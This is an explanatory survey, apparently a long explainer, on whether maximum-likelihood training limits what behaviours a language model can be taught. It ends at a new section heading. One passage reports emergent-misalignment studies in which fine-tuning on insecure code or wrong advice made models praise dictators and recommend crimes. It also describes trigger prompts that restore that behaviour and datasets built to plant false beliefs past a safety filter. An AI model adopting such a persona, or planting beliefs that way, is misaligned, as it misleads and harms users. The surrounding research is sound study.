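# Does maximum-likelihood training limit what behaviour a model can be taught, and can the training objective be learned?

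## Maximum likelihood training and what it means to teach a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude all start by collecting a great deal of example text and adjusting the underlying language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model gives that text high probability. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Some researchers think it limits which behaviours a developer can teach, and that developers should change the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. A few would have an algorithm learn the objective. Others reply that the objective is fine and the problem is the examples. Much of this disagreement depends on what the likelihood objective does when it works perfectly, which can be worked out mathematically.

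### Language models as distributions over text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, a model with parameters $\theta$ computes the probability of the whole as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. At each position the network outputs one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. After the words "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020), a model could put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Tasks like translation and question answering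 are also conditional distributions, over output sequences given an input sequence (Kasy, 2026, *Large Language Models and Transformers*). A chatbot's reply is a draw from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response.

Maximum likelihood training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training data $\mathcal{D}$, also called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

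Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model assigns the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.25. The losses on the two tokens are $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ and $-\ln 0.25 = 1.386$, for a total of 2.079 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This equals $-\ln 0.125$, the loss on the whole sequence. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occurred, so it doesn't matter how the model spread the other 0.75 over the rest of the vocabulary at the second position.

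Developers use this loss in pretraining on large amounts of raw web text and code, in midtraining on a smaller, curated corpus, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example responses. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that the formula stays the same and only the data change. SFT also adds what Lambert calls a completion mask in *Course Prereqs*, a set of lecture notes on training methods. With this mask, response tokens count towards the loss, while prompt tokens only condition the prediction. To teach a model to answer in French, or to refuse requests for malware, a developer therefore obtains responses of that kind and trains the model on them with the same loss.

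### What a perfect fit would be

Take one context and let $\mu(v)$ be the share of cases in which token $v$ comes next in the data. The expected loss at that context splits in two:

$$-\sum_v \mu(v) \log p(v) = H(\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p) = \sum_v \mu(v) \log \frac{\mu(v)}{p(v)}$$

The entropy $H(\mu)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, called the forward KL. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = \mu$. Minimising NLL is therefore the same as minimising forward KL, and the minimum is the data distribution. For instance, if "yes" follows a context 70% of the time and "no" 30%, a model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average NLL of 0.611 nats. An overconfident model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.765 nats, even though it is right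 that "yes" is more likely. The difference of 0.154 nats is the KL divergence.

Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The log score is one of many. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, also train models on the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, and the spherical score, which is based on the angle between two probability vectors. The log score is the only proper score that is local, i.e. that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome. All three scores have the same optimum, so if swapping one for another changes a model's behaviour, the reason must be that real models fit imperfectly and different losses lead to different imperfect fits.

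Saunshi and colleagues state this result only for contexts that occur in the corpus. They also show that when word vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, a softmax built on them may match the data only along certain directions. A model at the optimum reproduces the data's faults too. *PretrainRL* (2026) traces much of models' tendency to state falsehoods to the uneven frequency of facts in the pretraining corpus.

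Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \mu)$, which averages over the model's outputs instead of the data. It is large when the model produces text that is very unlikely under the target. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the difference with a target that has two peaks and a model that can form only one. Minimising forward KL spreads the model across both peaks, while minimising reverse KL fits it closely to one of them.

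### The gradient

Training moves the parameters a small step at a time down the slope of the loss, so the slope shows what a single example does. Since $\log p_v = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, the loss on an observed token $o$ is $-z_o + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $y$ is the one-hot target, a vector with 1 at the observed token and 0 elsewhere. (*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) has the derivation in full.) With three tokens at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third one observed, the gradient is 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. A step downhill raises the third logit and lowers the other two in proportion to the probability they already had. The first token might be a perfect synonym and the second a howler; nothing in the gradient reflects that.

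As the probability of the observed token falls towards zero, its gradient entry approaches −1, so the gradient is largest for the tokens the model considered least likely. This is useful for teaching something new, but less useful when the unlikely token is a typo. Under reverse KL, by contrast, a token that the model almost never produces gets almost no direct gradient. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the reverse KL gradient and finds that the model's own probability for a token multiplies the whole expression.

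Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that matched a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to a teacher distribution using each direction of KL in turn. On news facts the model did not already know, forward KL reached 38.00% accuracy and reverse KL 11.00%. On tool use, which the model could already partly do (34.02%), the gap was narrower, at 66.30% against 55.67%. The experiment covers one model and two datasets, and the reverse-KL runs reused the other settings from the forward-KL runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps don't mean much, but the pattern is what the formulas predict.

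Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use the gradient to find the distribution towards which a loss pulls the model at a given moment. For any differentiable token loss with logit gradient $g$, they compute this distribution as $Q = p - g$ and call it the target distribution. For NLL, the target is the one-hot vector. They object that this trains the model to be too certain, because the demonstrated token is rarely the only good continuation.

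This is consistent with the earlier result that the optimum is the data distribution, because when a context recurs many times with different continuations, the one-hot pulls average out to $\mu$. But an SFT dataset may hold just one response to each prompt. The distribution in the file is then one-hot, even if the people who wrote the responses would have written different ones on another day. What counts as a perfect fit therefore depends heavily on whether "the data" means the file or the process that produced it.

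### Scoring the model's own text

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces examples with a score. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward function returns a number $r(x, y)$. The number might come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second model that people's preferences have shaped. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the basic method follows the policy gradient:

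$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the same term as likelihood training, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. It differs in the source of the text, which is the model itself (hence "on-policy data"), and in the weight on each response. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the update amounts to likelihood training on the model's own correct answers.

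*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) gives an exact relation between standard RL and maximum likelihood. If $P$ is the model's chance of solving a given prompt, standard RL maximises $P$, while maximum likelihood on the event "the answer is correct" maximises $\log P$. The gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ multiplied by $1/P$, which is 100 for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time and 2 for one it solves half the time. The paper also shows that the standard RL objective is the first term in a series expansion of the likelihood objective.

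Researchers often use a shorthand that describes SFT as a forward-KL objective and RL as a reverse-KL one, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does. The description of RL is exact when the objective includes a bonus for entropy (varied output). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising reverse KL to a target in which each response has probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Without the bonus, nothing in the objective favours variety, so a model that always gives one top-scoring response is optimal.

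### Three things "the objective is a bottleneck" can mean

Lambert describes the common goal of all these methods as moving the model's distribution over responses towards the behaviour that people want. That is a workable definition. A behaviour is a property of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ across the prompts that people will actually send, and teaching it by likelihood means finding data with that property and minimising NLL. The complaint that the objective gets in the way could then be any of these:

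1. The wrong-optimum claim: no possible training data would make the NLL optimum the wanted behaviour.
2. The cost claim: such data could exist, but they are too expensive to obtain.
3. The generalisation claim: the model fits its data well and still does something unwanted on prompts that the data do not cover.

The wrong-optimum claim is the boldest and the easiest to dispute. On every context in the data, the optimum of maximum-likelihood training is the data distribution. So if someone can specify the behaviour as a distribution over responses, training on demonstrations drawn from that distribution has the behaviour as its optimum, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it. The claim is somewhat more plausible for an inflexible model, since a forward-KL fit to two good styles of answer might be a poor blend of both, but the developer can then delete one of the styles from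 the data. Defending the claim therefore requires a behaviour that is hard to specify in advance. One candidate is admitting ignorance of exactly the facts that a particular model lacks, because no fixed set of responses is right for every model.

It is much more plausible that maximum likelihood makes some behaviours harder to teach, because demonstrations have to come from a person or system that can already do the task. A model could generate its own, with a checker to discard the failures, but if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each usable demonstration takes about a thousand samples, and if it never succeeds, there are none. Swamy and colleagues give a theoretical reason to care about this difficulty. They show that under idealised assumptions (exact optimisation, and reward models and policies that can express the same set of functions), fitting a reward model to preferences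 and then running RL reaches the same solution as direct maximum likelihood on the preference data. In practice, the two-stage method tends to work better. After experiments on summarisation, the explanation they find best supported is that for many tasks it is simpler to learn to judge outputs well than to produce good ones, so learning a reward model first narrows the search. On this account, maximum likelihood has the right solution in principle, and RL helps by making it easier to find from limited data. Whether to call that a limit of the objective or of the data is partly a matter of taste, and the useful question is whether a different objective can teach the behaviour using information that is easier to obtain.

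*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the generalisation claim with a small transformer trained on strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. When given prompts like *abaa*, which already break the second rule and so never occur in training, the model still balanced the counts in 43.7% of its completions, averaged over 20 runs. Two other models, one trained with an extra loss term on helpful data and the other with an extra term on deliberately bad data, reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on these prompts. This is possible because a prompt with zero probability in the data contributes nothing to the forward KL, so the loss is the same whatever the model does there. The problem remains even when every prompt has some small probability.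 The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that a model can come arbitrarily close to the data in KL and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

This shows that low NLL does not determine behaviour away from the data, but not that another loss on the same data would do better, since any loss computed only on those contexts has the same limitation. The experiment changed the behaviour by adding a new loss term on new data, so both those who blame the loss and those who blame the data can cite it.

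Another concern is that errors build up in long outputs. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, accept that perfectly minimising cross-entropy would recover the true distribution. They object that real models always retain some error, and that one early mistake leads the model into contexts that were rare in its training text.

Published versions of the bottleneck argument tend to mix these claims. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, attribute SFT's limited generalisation to NLL. They grant that NLL is classically optimal for a model trained from scratch, but argue that fine-tuning may violate the assumptions behind that result, because the model already has relevant knowledge and the demonstrations can be long and noisy. Their objection about noise is close to the cost claim, because clean demonstrations would remove the problem. The rest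 of their argument is the generalisation claim, and neither part depends on the wrong-optimum claim being true.

### Inner and outer objectives

When people fine-tune a model, a low NLL is only a means to an end. The inner objective is the loss or reward that directly updates the model, and the outer objective is the measure by which people judge the result and adjust the inner one, such as test accuracy or user ratings. The two can move in opposite directions. Jelassi and colleagues report that RL on automatically checked answers can make a model better at passing coding tests while its cross-entropy on held-out examples gets worse. People usually make the adjustments by hand. They look at the test results, change the data or a setting, and train again. Song and colleagues keep the loss fixed and adjust which data the model is trained on and when, judging those choices by the final model.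 With a learned objective, the adjustable part is in the loss, target, weighting or reward, and an algorithm fits that part to data or feedback. When the fitting requires the outcome of an inner training run, the problem is bilevel optimisation. Someone still has to choose the outer measure or supply the feedback, and a behaviour that affects neither cannot shape the learned objective.

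## Behaviours that imitation by likelihood teaches poorly

Complaints about likelihood training tend to start from a specific failure: a model repeats itself, picks up a bad habit nobody meant to teach, goes off course in a long task, invents an answer, or commits to a first step without having worked out the last. Researchers have traced each failure to some feature of training on examples. Some explanations concern the loss itself, while others would apply to almost any training on the same data.

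### No separate penalty for bad text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Diversity or Precision?* that, in reinforcement learning terms, the NLL gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of $1/p$ for the observed token, where $p$ is its probability, and zero for every other token. The other tokens lose probability only because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one. A developer who knows that a particular continuation is bad therefore can't use that knowledge with plain NLL.

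Repetition is the classic example. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer transformer on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Duplicates made up 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations, against 0.6% in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

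$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of tokens to discourage, which are those that have already appeared, except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the NLL gradient was 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. If the first token is an unwanted repeat and $\alpha = 1$, the gradient becomes 1.0, 0 and −1.0. The penalty doubles the downward push on the repeat and removes the push on the second token.

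The penalty cut four-word repetition from 44.2% to 28.3%. Welleck and colleagues then applied a similar penalty to repeated sequences in the model's own continuations, which cut repetition to 5.8% after 1,500 updates. Perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72.

Unlikelihood training has a side effect. Once the repeat has a probability above 0.5, the gradient on the second token in the example turns negative, so training starts to promote a word that is merely irrelevant. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, avoid this with a contrastive loss, which compares the logit $z$ of the correct token directly with those of a set $S_t$ of recent tokens:

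$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{CT}}_t = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c \in S_t} e^{\,z_c - z_{x_t}}\Bigr)$$

Tokens outside the comparison get no gradient from this term, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss still applies alongside it. When GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, generated text greedily, its four-word repetition rate was 50.93% after cross-entropy training, 33.90% with the token-level unlikelihood penalty and 0.80% with the contrastive loss. The rate in human text was 1.14%, so the contrastive model repeated itself less than human writers do. With the contrastive loss, the headline perplexity, measured on 512-token sequences, rose only from 18.01 to 18.72, but perplexity on 50-token sequences rose from 25.95 to 64.01.

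Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective itself is at fault, which seems too strong. Human text hardly repeats itself, so a model that matched it perfectly would hardly repeat itself either, as long as its output was a random draw from its distribution. Greedy decoding is not a random draw, and a string of top choices can look quite unlike typical text even under a perfect model. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the cross-entropy model dropped to 1.73% repetition when they sampled each token from the 50 likeliest, with no retraining at all. Sampling isn't a complete answer, though. Researchers familiar with language models preferred Welleck and colleagues' best model to a likelihood-trained one with a popular sampling method 83% of the time. (Crowdworkers preferred it 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant.)

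This is decent evidence that likelihood training can be an inefficient way to teach a behaviour. A penalty on repetition takes a few lines of code, whereas ordinary text conveys the rule only through the absence of repeats, and a model that fits the text imperfectly can miss it. It is less clear how much a general-purpose penalty helps. Wu and colleagues trained models of up to 20 billion parameters on a curated corpus, penalising every token outside the 100 most likely, and the results matched or slightly beat those from plain cross-entropy.

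### Which features of an example to copy

Every demonstration has many properties, and likelihood training makes all of them more probable together. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. A developer who wanted only the capitals could not have detected the unwanted Spanish from the training loss, because every example had both traits.

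In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security vulnerabilities, then asked it questions unrelated to code. It sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In a control condition, the user's request presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

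The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated prompts for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively.

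According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it remains contested why such narrow data has such broad effects. Nadaf sets out two accounts. In the first, careless advice is evidence about what kind of author is writing, and the model becomes more like that kind of author in all contexts. In the second, the breadth is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the parameter changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Several findings favour the first account. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Shifting the original model's activity in that direction caused misalignment, and shifting misaligned models' activity the opposite way suppressed it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models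 and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

When Nadaf blocked a set of such directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the chosen set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Betley and colleagues' control did not replicate cleanly on the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf used. Training on insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the educational version led to 4.5 to 8.0%.

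This evidence supports the generalisation claim, since the models fit their training data and misbehave elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence against maximum-likelihood training in particular, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning. They used a grader that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. This training included no demonstrations, but the model still became broadly misaligned in many areas.

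Changing the data can also fix much of the problem without changing the loss. Tan and colleagues trained a model on responses written in Spanish and in capitals, putting the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example. When they removed the instruction at test time, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. The gradient $p - y$ may explain this. With the instruction in the prompt, Spanish words are already likely, so they produce little gradient, while capitals are still unlikely and produce more. The same method with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 benign examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

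These repairs may be less thorough than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model whose training mix contained 10% insecure code showed no misalignment on standard questions, but showed some when the prompt resembled the coding data. Tan and colleagues also found that the test prompt "You write insecure code" could bring misaligned answers back. Adjusting the optimisation has not provided an easy fix so far. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a search over learning schedules found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Other researchers try to change the training rule itself by selecting which part of each gradient to apply.

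### Training on someone else's prefixes

During training, a model predicts each token from the preceding training text, a practice known as teacher forcing, but in use it predicts each token from text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) attributes the build-up of errors in long outputs to it.

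Suppose a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong when it follows correct text and, in the worst case, gets every token wrong after its first mistake. In a 100-token response, the first mistake falls on any given position with a probability of about 0.001. The expected number of wrong tokens is therefore about $0.001 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) \approx 5$, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. Doubling the length roughly quadruples this number. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for a student model trained on a teacher's text. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) recounts the history of the standard remedies. DAgger, from 2011, trains a learner on the situations that its own actions lead to, with an expert supplying the right action in each. Later methods, including the feature-matching method of Jelassi and colleagues, use the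 model's own output in training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic argument fails for the loss that language models actually use. They study a learner that picks a policy (here, a language model) from a set $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ complete demonstrations by an expert. For an expert whose behaviour is deterministic, minimising NLL guarantees, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

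$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^\star$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned model and $R$ is the largest total reward a response can earn. The length of the response, $H$, does not appear. The older bound, for a learner that simply minimises its number of wrong steps, has an extra factor of $H$.

Two facts explain the improvement. The sum of token losses is the negative log-probability of the entire response, so minimising it controls errors over whole responses as well as at single steps. Also, the model's prefix is identical to the expert's until the model makes its first mistake, so the chance that it departs from the expert somewhere is the same whether it is measured on the expert's text or the model's.

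The theorem makes several assumptions, some of them demanding. The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert (realisability), and the learner must find the minimum. The total reward must stay within a fixed range as responses get longer. That suits a proof that is either right or wrong, but if every token can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the bound grows with length. The complexity of the model class, $\log|\Pi|$, must not grow with length either, which is reasonable for transformers because they use the same parameters at every position. The expert must also be deterministic, which human writers are not. For an expert who varies in the same situation, Foster and colleagues still get a bound without $H$ when total reward is limited, but the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance stayed level or improved as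 tasks got longer, which is consistent with the theory. Small tests on text generation mostly agreed, though the results were "more nuanced".

Realisability is the assumption that matters most for language, because no network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole responses, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to a fixed maximum for ones with no overlap. In some cases the best model in the class has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but minimising NLL selects one whose error is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, capped at the maximum, where $H$ is the response length in tokens. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and a 1,000-token response, NLL can therefore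 select a useless model even though the class contains a nearly perfect one.

They also prove that no objective that sums losses on individual tokens can avoid this factor of $H$ in the worst case, and that this limit applies to methods in the DAgger family. Another estimator does avoid the factor, but it is computationally impractical. So replacing the log loss with another token-level loss, even a learned one, cannot remove the factor in the worst case.

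This nearly confirms the wrong-optimum claim for inflexible models, because more data from the same expert would not help. The literal claim still fails, because NLL would recover the best model in the class if it were trained on that model's demonstrations, although nobody has that model to generate them.

The evidence on how often real models are in the bad case is patchy. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures compounding directly in a model of stock-market messages. Over 500 generated messages, the divergence from real data grew 3.1-fold, and further training with a different objective removed 26% of the build-up. In language models, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that performance on a long task improves when the model can see fewer of its own past turns, and attributes this to the errors they contain. Likelihood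 training might even encourage the effect, since a text that already has several mistakes probably does contain more. But training on a model's own imperfect prefixes can make results worse. For a system that retrieves documents in several steps, *S²LMR* (2026) reports that such training made little difference at the training length and did increasingly worse than teacher forcing as contexts grew.

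### Answers that depend on what the learner knows

In an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised learning is not enough to stop a model from making things up. He started from the idea that a pretrained model already holds many facts, with varying confidence, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to turn those facts into answers. If a demonstration correctly states a fact the model lacks, training teaches the model to produce confident specifics without any basis for them. If the demonstration is "I don't know" and the model does hold the fact, training teaches it to withhold knowledge. The right demonstration therefore depends on which facts the model holds, and the person writing it can't see those. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same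 problem, because the stronger model holds different facts.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring whatever the model says. If a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, a model with a probability $q$ of being right expects $q - 3(1 - q)$ points from answering, which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.75. The grader needs to know the right answer but doesn't need to know what the model knows. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) probably gives the clearest explanation of why RL should be better than demonstrations.

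Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination begins in pretraining. They relate generating text to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements could also be used as a classifier, by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. They prove that the model's generation error rate is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, minus some terms that are usually small. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that the classifier could use. If 20% of the birthdays in the training corpus appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no mistakes.

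A model could avoid the bound by always declining to answer, but it would then fit the corpus badly. The bound concerns what a learner can infer from a limited sample, so it supports the generalisation claim and doesn't contradict the earlier result that the exact NLL optimum on an error-free corpus is error-free.

The second half of the paper discusses why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and often scores better. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is the 3-point penalty above when $t = 0.75$. On this view, the outer objective is partly at fault, and switching from demonstrations to RL would not help if the reward used the benchmarks' scoring rule.

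Schulman's argument is the strongest case for the wrong-optimum claim, and it holds for a fixed set of demonstrations written without testing what the model knows. But a developer can test the model first, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune on the result with ordinary NLL. There is some reason to expect this to work, because fine-tuned models faced with unfamiliar questions tend to imitate the responses that accompanied unfamiliar questions in their training data. The labels go out of date as the model changes, so the developer has to retest it from time to time. The procedure also needs a way to check the answers, as RL does. The cost claim therefore applies here, because a ready-made dataset lacks the information about this particular model that the behaviour requires.

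A model's existing beliefs can affect more than its honesty about facts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on false but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. In maths, training on the mildest errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, while training on the worst errors led to misaligned answers on over 60%. The fine-tuned models gave the wrong answers when asked, yet still put more probability on the correct ones in multiple-choice tests.

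In a second experiment, they taught the model twelve false claims about current events. For each claim, they generated one dataset by instructing a model to assert the claim and never admit it was false, and another by describing a world in which the claim was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, and the model generally ended up believing the claim more. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset. The datasets also differ in wording, so belief may not explain the difference in misalignment. If it does, the same correct update to a model's knowledge could be harmless for one model but damaging for another that doesn't accept it.

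### Plans that the text does not show

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task that is simple to solve but that standard training fails to teach. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one central node. It lists the connections in random order, then names the central node and the end of one path. The model has to write out the path between them. For example, if the connections are 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, the start is 7 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2.

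Only the first step is hard. To choose 5 over 3, the model has to look ahead or trace the path backwards from the goal. After that, it can find each node by looking up which connection leaves the previous one. Teacher forcing makes this lookup available from the start of training, since the true previous node is always in the prefix. The model learns the lookup quickly, and the later tokens then provide almost no gradient. The model has to learn the first step from a single token, and the loss doesn't reward a partly correct search.

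In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, models trained this way learned to follow a path but chose the first step at random. With five paths, they reached the goal about 20% of the time on new problems of the same kind they had trained on.

A model that predicts one token at a time can still express a plan, and planning gives the lowest loss on this task. Guessing among five paths gives an NLL of $\ln 5 = 1.609$ nats on the first step, whereas planning gives zero. Gradient descent nevertheless fails to reach this optimum with a practical amount of data or computation. Reversing the order of the answer makes the task easy, because each node on the way back from the goal has only one neighbour nearer the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had some success with teacherless training, which keeps the log loss but removes the shortcut by hiding the true prefix, so that the model must predict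 the whole answer from the prompt. The task is a strong example of a behaviour that likelihood training makes impractical to learn without ruling it out, and the difficulty comes from how training presents the answer.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to tasks with many good answers. In one task, the model has to learn a hidden graph of parents and children from examples, then produce new triplets of two siblings followed by their parent. This imitates a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question. Each child would be easy to produce if the parent came first, but because the siblings come first, the model has to choose a parent it hasn't yet written. A second task asks for triangles in a hidden graph, and two more ask for lists of connections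 that form a circle or a line when put in the right order.

The score for a set $T$ of generated answers is

$$\text{creativity}(T) = \frac{\text{number of distinct answers in } T \text{ that are valid and not in the training data}}{|T|}$$

If a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are valid, but 500 of those are copied from the training set and the other 400 include only 300 distinct ones, it scores 0.3. A model can be highly accurate and still score zero if it only recites its training examples. Teacherless training raised this score for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on all four tasks and reduced the share of memorised answers. The effect appears even where the model needs to look only two tokens ahead, and for some of the tasks no reordering of the tokens removes the difficulty. Next-token training does learn these tasks, though not very well, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe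 the problem as an inefficient use of data, in contrast to the outright failure on the star graph.

They also made the model's answers more varied by putting a random string in front of each training example and giving the trained model a new random string each time it generated an answer. Even with greedy decoding, this produced about as much creativity as the usual random sampling of tokens, and sometimes more. Their explanation is that choosing one idea at the start is easier than keeping track of many and averaging over them at every token. This method changes only the input, not the loss.

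These are small symbolic tasks, chosen because originality can be measured in them, and they require the model to plan without writing anything down. A model that can write out its working before answering could trace the star graph backwards, or list some punchlines before choosing one. Demonstrations that include such working turn an unwritten plan into a series of easy predictions, but somebody has to supply the working or find a way for the model to discover it.

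## Changing the shape of the loss by hand

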